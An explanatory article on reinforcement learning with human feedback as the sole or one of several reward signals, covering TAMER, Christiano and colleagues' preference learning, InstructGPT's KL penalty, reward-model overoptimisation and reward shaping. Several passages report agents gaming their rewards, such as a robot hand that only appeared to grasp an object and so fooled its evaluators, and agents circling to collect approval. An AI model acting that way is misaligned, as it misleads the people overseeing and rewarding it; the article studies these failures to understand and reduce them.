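# Human feedback as the only reward signal and as one signal among several in reinforcement learning

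## What it means for human feedback to be exclusive or mixed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numbers that rate its behaviour. The numbers can come from the task itself, like the score in a video game, or from people who judge the system's behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements, and it became widely known through its use in training OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Many systems combine human judgements with another source, such as a game score, a second group of people, another AI model, or a program that checks whether an answer is correct. When human feedback is the only source, the system's designers have nothing to check it against. With several sources they can make that check, but they also have to decide what to do when the sources disagree.

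### Rewards, returns and reward models

The learning system is called the agent. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. It chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the temperature of a room, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the agent switches the heater on or off more or less at random. Training shifts its policy towards the choices that brought more reward.

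What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards over time:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a thermostat that misses the range on the first step and hits it on the next two collects 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Language model training usually treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action, with a single reward at the end, so there is nothing to discount.

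The thermostat runs on an environment reward, which a formula computes from the task without human judgement. Such a formula is much harder to write for a robot that tidies a living room. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that having people rate every move directly would take far too much of their time, because agents of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead had people judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions and used those judgements to train a reward model, a second network that predicts what people would think of the rest. The raters watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, rather than giving scores.

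To get from choices to scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assigns every item a hidden score r and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose clip A has a score of 2 and clip B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a person picks A. A difference of 3 would give 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Chess similarly uses the gap between two players' Elo ratings to predict who wins. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model had assigned to the person's choice, which here is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B.

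Two features of the formula matter once other signals come in, and the first is how it explains inconsistent choices. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the formula by supposing that a person perceives the reward of each option plus a random disturbance, and picks whichever looks larger. The formula follows exactly if the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. It therefore treats every inconsistent choice as noise around a single set of scores.

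Comparisons also don't fix the zero point of the reward. Scores of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as 2 and 1. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model's output to an average of zero and a constant spread before training on it. When the reward model is the only source of reward, this rescaling is largely a matter of convenience. But if someone adds a 5-point penalty for breaking things, the scale determines how much nice-looking tidying would offset a broken vase.

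### One source or several

The distinction between exclusive and mixed feedback comes from *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 141 papers and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions. The ninth, "feedback exclusivity", is whether human feedback is the only source of feedback on the behaviour it judges or one of several.

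The running example is a household robot that arrives with general training and has to learn the habits of its new home. If the robot learns only from its owner's comments, the feedback is exclusive. It becomes mixed if other residents give feedback too, for example because they want a book on a different shelf. It is also mixed if the environment supplies a signal, such as a penalty from a damage sensor that applies regardless of what people in the house think, or if the robot learns from a reward model in the cloud as well. A single owner can count as more than one source by giving more than one type of feedback.

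The formal definition depends on a target, which is the stretch of behaviour being judged. A target can be as small as putting down one object or as large as cleaning a whole room. Feedback is exclusive when exactly one source supplies a value for the target. It is mixed when two or more sources do and their values can differ in a way that expresses "an actual underlying difference in feedback value". Repeated measurements of one source do not make feedback mixed. An owner who rates the same folded shirt 4 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday is still one noisy source. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such noise by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This assumption lowers the 0.73 in the earlier example to 0.71 and caps the predicted probability at 0.95, however far apart the two clips are.

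Metz and colleagues' table defining the dimension lists RLHF of language models as a single-source case, but their text counts other users who judge the same target as further sources. Comparisons for language models usually come from many raters, so the same system could be classified either way. In practice, it can also be hard to tell a real difference between raters from noise. Suppose the robot's owner always prefers books on the upper shelf, a partner always prefers the lower one, and the designer pools equal numbers of their comparisons without recording who made which. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the two shelves equal scores, exactly as it would if one person had tossed a coin each time. It seems most accurate to treat the two people as separate sources, even though the pooled training data no longer distinguishes them.

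Metz and colleagues note that bias is difficult to measure when human feedback is the only reward source, because there is no reference to compare it with. If the owner consistently overrates fast work, designers cannot detect this from the owner's ratings alone, but they might with a damage sensor. Adding sources also increases the variance of the estimates when the sources disagree, and Metz and colleagues recommend collecting more samples to address this.

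### Signals that share a model but never judge the same behaviour

Because the definition is about targets, it leaves out a now-common kind of mixing, in which signals for different targets train the same network. If the owner rates only the tidying and the damage sensor works only in the kitchen, no action receives two values, so the feedback is exclusive for every target. But because the network is shared, a change that makes the robot more careful around glassware may also make it slower at folding shirts.

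Language models often learn this way. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) writes the training goal as a weighted sum over domains:

J = α₁E[R₁(p, y)] + α₂E[R₂(p, y)] + …

Here p is a prompt, y is the model's response, E is the average over prompts and responses, and α₁, α₂ and so on are the shares of the training data that come from each domain. The prompt's domain determines which scorer applies. A mathematics problem goes to R₁, which might check the answer, and a coding problem goes to R₂, which might run tests. But every term in the sum changes the parameters of the same policy. Each domain has a gradient, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises its score fastest. When two gradients point in partly opposite directions, a small step along one lowers the other domain's score.

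Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, measured the effect of combining a human-derived reward signal with an automatic one. The model received a reward for correct answers to mathematics prompts, while a reward model that predicts preferences scored its responses to chat prompts. When a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics first and chat second, its chat score ended 9.6 points below that of a model trained on chat alone. In the opposite order, its mathematics score ended only 1.3 points below that of a mathematics-only model. Cai and colleagues link this asymmetry to mathematics training usually narrowing the range of responses a model produces and chat training widening it, so a model that starts with mathematics explores less when it gets to chat. When every batch mixed both kinds of prompt, the model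 still scored below the mathematics-only model on mathematics, even with 90% mathematics prompts.

Other studies differ on how much training on one kind of task harms performance on another. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn, each with its own reward. The mathematics score reached 66.49 after its own stage, then fell to 59.90 after question answering and 57.66 after creative writing. A short return to mathematics raised it to 66.04, which suggests that the later stages had displaced the skill without erasing it. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found only small interference among domains such as mathematics, coding and science, and found that domains heavy in reasoning helped one another. All of its rewards were verifiable, meaning that automatic checks produced them. Human preferences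 do not fully explain the difference, because most of the loss that Ding and colleagues recorded came at the question-answering stage, before creative writing. The size of the effect seems to depend on the particular tasks and their order, and nobody can yet predict it from the types of reward involved.

This problem differs from the bookshelf one, where the owner and the partner want the book on different shelves and no policy can satisfy both. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, a good mathematics model and a good chat model both existed, and a system that sent each prompt to the right one would have kept the full performance of both. The drop in performance came from trying to fit both into one set of parameters, and better training methods can reduce it.

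### Objective, evidence or guidance

A signal can play three roles in training. It can be an objective that the agent should maximise, evidence about an objective that nobody observes directly, or guidance that helps the agent find good behaviour without defining what counts as good.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers only work in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective". It excludes reward shaping, where designers add an extra reward to the task's own to speed up learning, because there the human input supplements an existing objective. The test concerns only what defines the objective, so other reward signals can be present. For example, a robot could learn from its owner's feedback and from a built-in bonus for trying new things, and the owner alone would still decide what counts as success.

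The clearest example of a signal treated as evidence is one that looks like an objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She does not think of lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it. The paper proposes that the robot treat the function as an observation about what Alice intended, made when she was considering only ground without lava. A reward that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour on that ground, so the robot should consider it just as likely and avoid the lava because it is unsure. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the idea to comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and even switching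 the robot off. The robot treats each as an observation about a hidden reward function and updates its beliefs about that function by Bayes' rule.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) used human feedback to guide an agent that also learned from an environment reward. A trainer pressed buttons to approve or disapprove of the agent's actions, and the agent built a model of the trainer's responses. Only the environment reward specified optimal behaviour. Knox and Stone wrote that the human model "provides guidance but not an objective". When the agent learns from both at once, the model's influence grows in situations where the trainer has recently given feedback and slowly fades where no new feedback arrives. In the long run, the agent learns from the environment alone.

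How to interpret a conflict between human feedback and another signal depends on whether the feedback is the only reward signal or one of several. For example, a robot might dust a shelf quickly and get a thumbs-up from its owner, while its damage sensor detects a crack in a vase.

If both signals are objectives, the household wants two things that compete. Suppose fast dusting earns 2 points from the owner and −3 from the sensor, careful dusting earns 0 from both, and β is the weight on the owner's points. Fast dusting scores higher when 2β − 3 is above zero, or when β exceeds 1.5. Somebody has to choose β, because it represents how much the household cares about its time compared with its belongings, which can't be learned from more data about the vase.

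If both signals are evidence about whether the dusting was acceptable, one of them is misleading. Suppose acceptable and unacceptable jobs are equally common, the owner approves 70% of the acceptable ones and 30% of the others, and the sensor goes off in 5% of the acceptable ones and 90% of the others. If the two err independently, the chance that this job was unacceptable, given that the owner approved it and the sensor went off, is 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 89%. The owner probably missed the crack. More data helps in this case, and looking at the vase could show which signal was wrong.

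If the owner's approval is guidance and the sensor's signal is part of the environment reward, the designers have already decided that the sensor's signal takes precedence when the two conflict. The approval may have been useful early on, when it got the robot to pick up a duster at all. But the robot should now learn to do without it, so its weight β should shrink towards zero.

The formula alone may not show whether the designers meant the human signal as guidance or as part of the objective. Knox and Stone tested several methods for guidance, one of which adds β times the human signal to the environment reward and shrinks β after each episode. If β stays constant, the same sum makes the human signal a permanent part of the objective, and the robot may keep dusting quickly long after it has learned to dust without breaking anything.

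## Training with a human as the only reward signal

Knox and Stone trained agents with a human trainer's button presses as the only reward before they combined the presses with an environment reward. The trainer therefore decided what counted as good behaviour. Later systems used comparisons instead of button presses, and language models instead of game-playing agents. In all of these systems, the reward can keep rising while the behaviour gets worse, so the decline can't be detected from the reward alone.

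### Learning from button presses

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a system called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Knox and Stone tested it on Tetris and on mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve of its behaviour and another to disapprove.

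TAMER starts by working out which action a press refers to. In Tetris the agent made less than one move per second, so trainers could respond to each move. In mountain car it acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than people can react. TAMER therefore divides the credit for a press among recent actions, according to the probability that the trainer was responding to each. For mountain car, Knox and Stone assumed a delay equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier. The action before it began 0.3 seconds before the press, so 0.1 seconds of it fall within the 0.4-second window and it gets 25% of the credit. The two actions before that get 37.5% each.

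The system then fits a model that predicts how the trainer would respond to any action in any situation. In these experiments the model was a weighted sum of numbers describing the situation and the action. If the model predicts 0.4 for a move and the trainer's press counts as 1, the error is 0.6, and the weights shift so that similar moves score higher. When the trainer presses nothing, the model does not change, because the trainer may have looked away or already be satisfied.

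Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It usually still tries enough different actions to learn, because when a trainer keeps disapproving of a bad action, its predicted approval falls until another action ranks higher. The agent ignores approval it might receive later, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

With an ordinary reward, an agent like this would do badly at mountain car. It would never back up one hill to gain speed for the other, because backing up brings no immediate benefit. But a trainer who understands the task approves of backing up because it will help the car climb the other hill, so the agent doesn't have to look ahead itself.

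Nine people trained Tetris agents in Knox and Stone's experiment, after being told to expect about ten minutes of practice and a 15-minute session. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines. Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learned from the game's own score, reached only about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Other automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games and cleared almost no lines in their first hundred games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. Human feedback quickly produced a decent player, but the trainers' knowledge of Tetris limited how much better it could get.

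### Why a far-sighted agent may avoid the goal

Ignoring future reward also protects the agent from human trainers' habit of giving more positive reward than negative. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents and found that 45 had given more positive reward than negative, while one had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines per game gave more positive reward overall.

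This generosity causes trouble if the agent adds up future approval and the task ends when it reaches a goal. Suppose a robot can reach the goal in ten steps and earns a reward of 1 for each. It can also walk in a circle, where the trainer approves of some steps and gives no feedback on others, for an average of 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.9, circling forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 and the path to the goal is worth about 6.5, so the robot goes to the goal. With γ = 0.99, circling is worth 50 and the path only about 9.6, so the robot circles. With γ = 1, the value of circling is infinite, and no finite reward for reaching the goal can exceed it. Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits".

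To test how common the problem is, Knox and Stone took models of 19 trainers' responses in mountain car and used each as the reward function for new agents with different discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst result, in which the car failed to reach the hilltop within 400 steps. With γ = 0.99, 18 did. Yet for every model, the agent with γ = 1 collected more predicted human reward than the agent with γ = 0. They watched agents trained on five of the models, and all of these agents were going in circles.

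These trainers had been teaching a short-sighted agent and might have pressed the keys differently for a far-sighted one. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which 42 people taught an agent to cross a small grid, with its discount factor set from the start to one of five values. Success still fell as γ rose. Some trainers tried to adapt, including one who was teaching a γ = 0.9 agent and reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But 35 of the 42 trained reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

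Short-sightedness also has a drawback, because the trainer has to teach the right move in every part of the grid. A far-sighted agent could learn where the goal is and find its own way there. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, made this possible by sending the agent straight back to the start when it reached the goal and having it treat that move as one more step of the same task. The agent could therefore keep receiving approval after reaching the goal. Agents with γ = 0.99 then learned successfully and could cope better with changes to the grid. The difficulty partly returned when the agents updated their estimates mainly for places near their current position, as many practical algorithms do.

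The circling showed in the time the agents took to reach the goal, which they never received as reward. A designer who looked only at the trainers' approval would have concluded that the far-sighted agents were better.

### Learning from comparisons

A person who chooses between two clips can't be too generous to both, so comparisons avoid the bias towards positive reward. But comparisons don't fix the zero point of the reward, so a reward model could still happen to give most steps a positive score. An agent might then avoid ending the task to collect more reward.

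The system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 took future rewards into account, but its episodes had no endings that the agent could learn to avoid. In the Atari games, the agent received no signal when it lost a life or when a game ended, so it experienced one continuous game. If every policy runs for the same length of time, adding a constant to the reward for each step adds the same amount to every policy's total and leaves their ranking unchanged. Christiano and colleagues removed the endings for a different reason. They wanted to learn from human preferences only, and an episode that stops when a robot falls over can act as a second signal that falling matters.

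Christiano and colleagues' system runs three processes at the same time. The policy acts and learns to maximise the reward model's predictions, a person chooses between pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, and the reward model keeps retraining on all the choices so far. The person compares whole clips, but the reward model scores single steps, and a clip's score is the sum of its steps' scores. To choose useful pairs, the system trains three reward models on different samples of the data and shows people the pairs on which the three disagree most. In some tasks this worked less well than picking pairs at random.

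They hid the true score from the agent and used it only to evaluate the result. They also ran the training with simulated comparisons, in which a program picked whichever clip had the higher true score. These runs show how much of any shortfall comes from human error and how much comes from learning from comparisons instead of from the true score.

| Task | Comparisons | Result relative to training on the true score |
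|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 | Nearly as good |
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 1,400 simulated | Slightly better |
| BeamRider and Pong | 3,300 simulated | Equal or close |
| Space Invaders and Breakout | Up to 5,500 simulated | Improved a lot but never caught up |
| Enduro | 5,500 human | Better |
| Qbert | 5,500 human | Failed to get past the first level |

In the racing game Enduro, the player scores by overtaking other cars, which an agent that starts with random moves rarely does. The people comparing clips rewarded any progress towards passing a car, so the agent could learn from their feedback long before it began to score. Similarly, a four-legged robot learned better from people than from simulated comparisons because Christiano and colleagues had asked the people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Human feedback may have failed in Qbert because short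 clips of the game can be confusing.

The feedback was cheap because raters took only three to five seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

However, feedback had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over. Later comparisons would have included such rallies, so people could have marked them down. People can also judge only what the agent does. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) points out that they can tell the agent little when its early behaviour lacks variety, and adds demonstrations by human experts to address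 this.

More comparisons don't help if people are mistaken about what they see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it stopped in front of the object, and the evaluators approved because it looked from the camera's angle as if it had a grip. The reward model had learned their judgements correctly, and more judgements from the same camera would have reinforced the error. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. A touch sensor in the hand could also have caught the error, but human feedback would then no longer have been the only reward signal.

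### Language models and the KL penalty

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this approach to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A reward model learned to predict the pairwise comparisons in each ranking (36 for a ranking of nine responses). Finally, the policy responded to about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model's scores as its reward and no human labels. People preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

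Most of the comparisons involved responses written before the last stage began. The reward model therefore had little to go on for responses of a very different kind, which the policy might start to produce as it learned. To discourage it from moving too far, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a cost from the reward for each response y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a fixed reference model, the one that had learned from the contractors' examples. If training raises a response's probability from 0.1 to 0.45, the logarithm is about 1.5 and the penalty is about 1.5β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The penalty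 is therefore called a KL penalty, and β sets its strength.

In one variant, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the policy to predict ordinary text of the kind GPT-3 had originally trained on. Training on human preferences had made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The added training undid much of this decline and hardly changed how much people liked the responses. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, lowering the reward considerably and never fully restoring reading comprehension.

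With these extra terms, it is less obvious that the human feedback is exclusive. By the definition of Metz and colleagues, a second source has to supply its own value for the behaviour. The KL penalty doesn't do this in any useful sense, because it doesn't rate the response. It penalises an excellent answer and a terrible one equally if training has raised their probabilities by the same factor. The credit for predicting ordinary text does express a separate goal, but it applies to passages of text rather than responses to prompts. The contractors' judgements, as the reward model predicts them, are therefore the only measure of how good a response is. This makes the feedback exclusive, although it doesn't mean that the judgements alone determine the result.

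How much the reference model matters can be worked out exactly. Leaving out the credit for ordinary text, the policy should maximise the following sum over all possible responses to a prompt:

J = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Now consider a policy π* that multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β):

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the expression for J makes the reference probabilities cancel:

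J = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y))

The policy does not affect β log Z. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so J is largest when π = π*. The best policy is therefore proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose the reference model gives a curt reply with probability 0.9 and a helpful one with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the curt reply has a weight of 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and the helpful one 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. The probability of the helpful reply rises to 0.74 / 1.64, or about 0.45, so the policy still gives the curt reply more often, even though the only reward signal is higher for the helpful one. With β = 0.1, the helpful reply has a weight of 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203, and its probability is almost 1.

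If the reward model scored the two replies equally, their probabilities would stay at 0.9 and 0.1 for any value of β. More generally, when the human judgements favour neither of two responses, their relative probabilities come from the reference model. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the likelihood. β sets how much weight the reward model has relative to the reference model.

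### When the reward model stops being a good guide

A smaller β does not always give better responses, because the reward model is imperfect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of this imperfection by using one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people and treating its scores as the truth. A second reward model, the proxy, learned to imitate the gold model, and a policy then trained on the proxy's scores. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its proxy score rose. Its gold score also rose at first, but then levelled off and fell, an effect called overoptimisation.

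A simple curve describes the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score is

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data. The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and a gold score of about 1.36. At a divergence of about 55 the score is back to zero, so the policy is no better than when it started.

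The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so Gao and colleagues could predict the gold score that a policy would reach. Larger policies began with better responses and gained less from training, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller policies.

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did little to help. At a given distance from the initial policy, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In their experiments, the penalty could keep the policy from moving too far, but so could stopping training earlier.

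Overoptimisation also occurs in some later methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly to fit the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to judge quality and found that the same curve fits these methods well. One suspected cause of the overoptimisation was a tendency to favour long answers. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the reference, but it did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

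More recent work looks at where the peak lies and how to get past it. A reward model trained on more comparisons should remain reliable further from the starting point, so the best distance must depend on the amount of human feedback. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the permitted KL divergence as a budget and studies how to set it based on the number of comparisons. On this view, a value of β that worked for one dataset may not be right for another.

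In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, rather than close to where it started. They argue that false high scores tend to occur where a small change in the response greatly changes the score, whereas a good response should usually stay good after a small change. Their method, gradient regularisation, penalises the policy when its expected reward changes steeply with its parameters.

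In one set of experiments they trained models of three sizes to follow instructions, and measured how often a judge preferred the result to a reference response. The model with 3 billion parameters gave these results:

| Training method | Preferred to the reference response |
|---|---|
| Imitation only, before reinforcement learning | 26.3% |
| Reward model with no penalty | 44.2% |
| Reward model with a KL penalty | 52.8% |
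| Reward model with gradient regularisation | 59.2% |

The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, stayed at 12.8% after reinforcement learning without a penalty, but reached 16.9% with the KL penalty and 18.5% with gradient regularisation. These results are more favourable to the KL penalty than those of Gao and colleagues, so its value seems to depend on the set-up. They also come from small models, and a language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, both supplied the preferences and served as the judge. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could fail if a reward model gives false high scores over a broad, flat region.

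They also tested a simpler remedy, which keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. In the formula for the best policy, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so resetting has the same optimum as using a smaller β. Five rounds with β = 0.5, for example, have the same optimum as one round with β = 0.1. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, however, a model with 1 billion parameters won 78.1% of comparisons with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference, and no fixed value of β closed the gap. The result evidently depends on how the policy changes during training as well as on the optimum. A larger model from a different family gained nothing from resets, winning 82.0% of comparisons with them and 82.5% without.

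According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams that built the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as checking a mathematical answer. This makes sense because a correct answer remains correct however far the policy has moved. A model of human preferences may become inaccurate as the policy moves, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty with such a model risks overoptimisation.

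All of these remedies address errors in how the reward model imitates its judge, but they do not correct the judge's own errors. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments is right by definition, so the experiments cannot include a case like the robot hand, in which people approved of the wrong thing. In such a case, even a policy that stayed at the peak of the curve would learn the behavior that people wrongly approved of. The measured curves therefore probably understate how far training on human feedback alone can go wrong in tasks that people find hard to judge.

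### Reasons to rely on people alone

Some tasks have no other measure to add to human feedback. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to the OpenAI post, writing a reward function by hand for the same task took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. Most requests to language models also lack another measure. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers, while classification and question answering, which are easier to score automatically, made up about 18%.

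Even when a measure exists, it may be the wrong one. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on two large collections of standard language tasks, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours InstructGPT, because the prompts came from the same source as its training prompts. But it suggests that plentiful data with automatic scores was a poor substitute for asking people what they wanted.

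Using only human feedback also means that no other reward can conflict with what the person wants. Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 comparisons, without the game score, to train an Enduro agent to drive level with the other cars instead of passing them. The game awards points for passing, so including its score would have rewarded the behavior they wanted to avoid. The designers would have had to weight the human feedback heavily enough to prevent this, and then check that the weight was still large enough as the agent got better at overtaking.

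This advantage is smaller when the person's wishes conflict with each other. The contractors for InstructGPT had to combine their judgments of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness into one ranking. Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The labelling instructions, rather than a numerical weight, settled the trade-off. Mistakes in such instructions can carry over into the model. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length when a question had a clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The contractors also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a reward signal that comes only from humans can still combine conflicting judgments from different people.

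Leaving other measures out of the reward also makes them more useful as checks. An agent that trains on a measure may learn to raise it in ways that defeat its purpose, and a good result is then weaker evidence that the human feedback worked. Christiano and colleagues knew that human feedback had failed in Qbert because the game score, which was not part of the agent's reward, stayed low. Ouyang and colleagues similarly tested InstructGPT on summaries and other tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The designer of a household robot could leave the damage sensor out of the reward for the same reason and read it at the end of each day, but the robot may then go on breaking things that it could have learned to avoid from the sensor.

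## Adding human feedback to an environment's reward

The simplest way to combine a human signal with an environment reward is to add them:

R′ = R + βH

Here R is the environment reward for a step, H is the human signal for the same step, and β is the weight on the human signal. Adding the human signal to speed up learning is called reward shaping. The term comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work with animals, which included training rats to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it.

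### How a bonus can change the best behaviour

The agent maximises the sum, and the policy that does this may not maximise R. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest. A trainer who praises progress and otherwise gives no feedback creates the same incentive.

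Suppose a household robot can move from A to B and from B to C. At C it can either step to the goal, which ends the task and earns 10 points from the environment, or return to A. The owner gives 1 point for each step toward the goal, including the last, and nothing for returning to A. With γ = 0.9, the direct route earns 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 from the environment and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 from the owner. Looping earns nothing from the environment and 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 from the owner in the first lap. Each lap is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 times the one before, so looping forever earns a total of 1.9 / (1 − 0.729), or about 7.01.

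If the owner's points are weighted by β, the direct route is worth 8.1 + 2.71β and the loop is worth 7.01β, so looping is better once β exceeds about 1.88. The loop is one of Knox and Stone's positive circuits, but here the environment reward favours going to the goal, and at lower values of β it outweighs the extra points from looping.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this problem at any size. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number, usually higher for states closer to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

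F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that adding F to the environment reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along a route through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Later terms cancel in the same way, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore receives the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀), so the bonus can't change which policy is best.

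If the task ends after a finite number of steps, the discounted potential of the final state, γᵀΦ(s_T), does not shrink to zero, and it could lead the agent to prefer one ending over another. Designers therefore usually give every final state a potential of 0.

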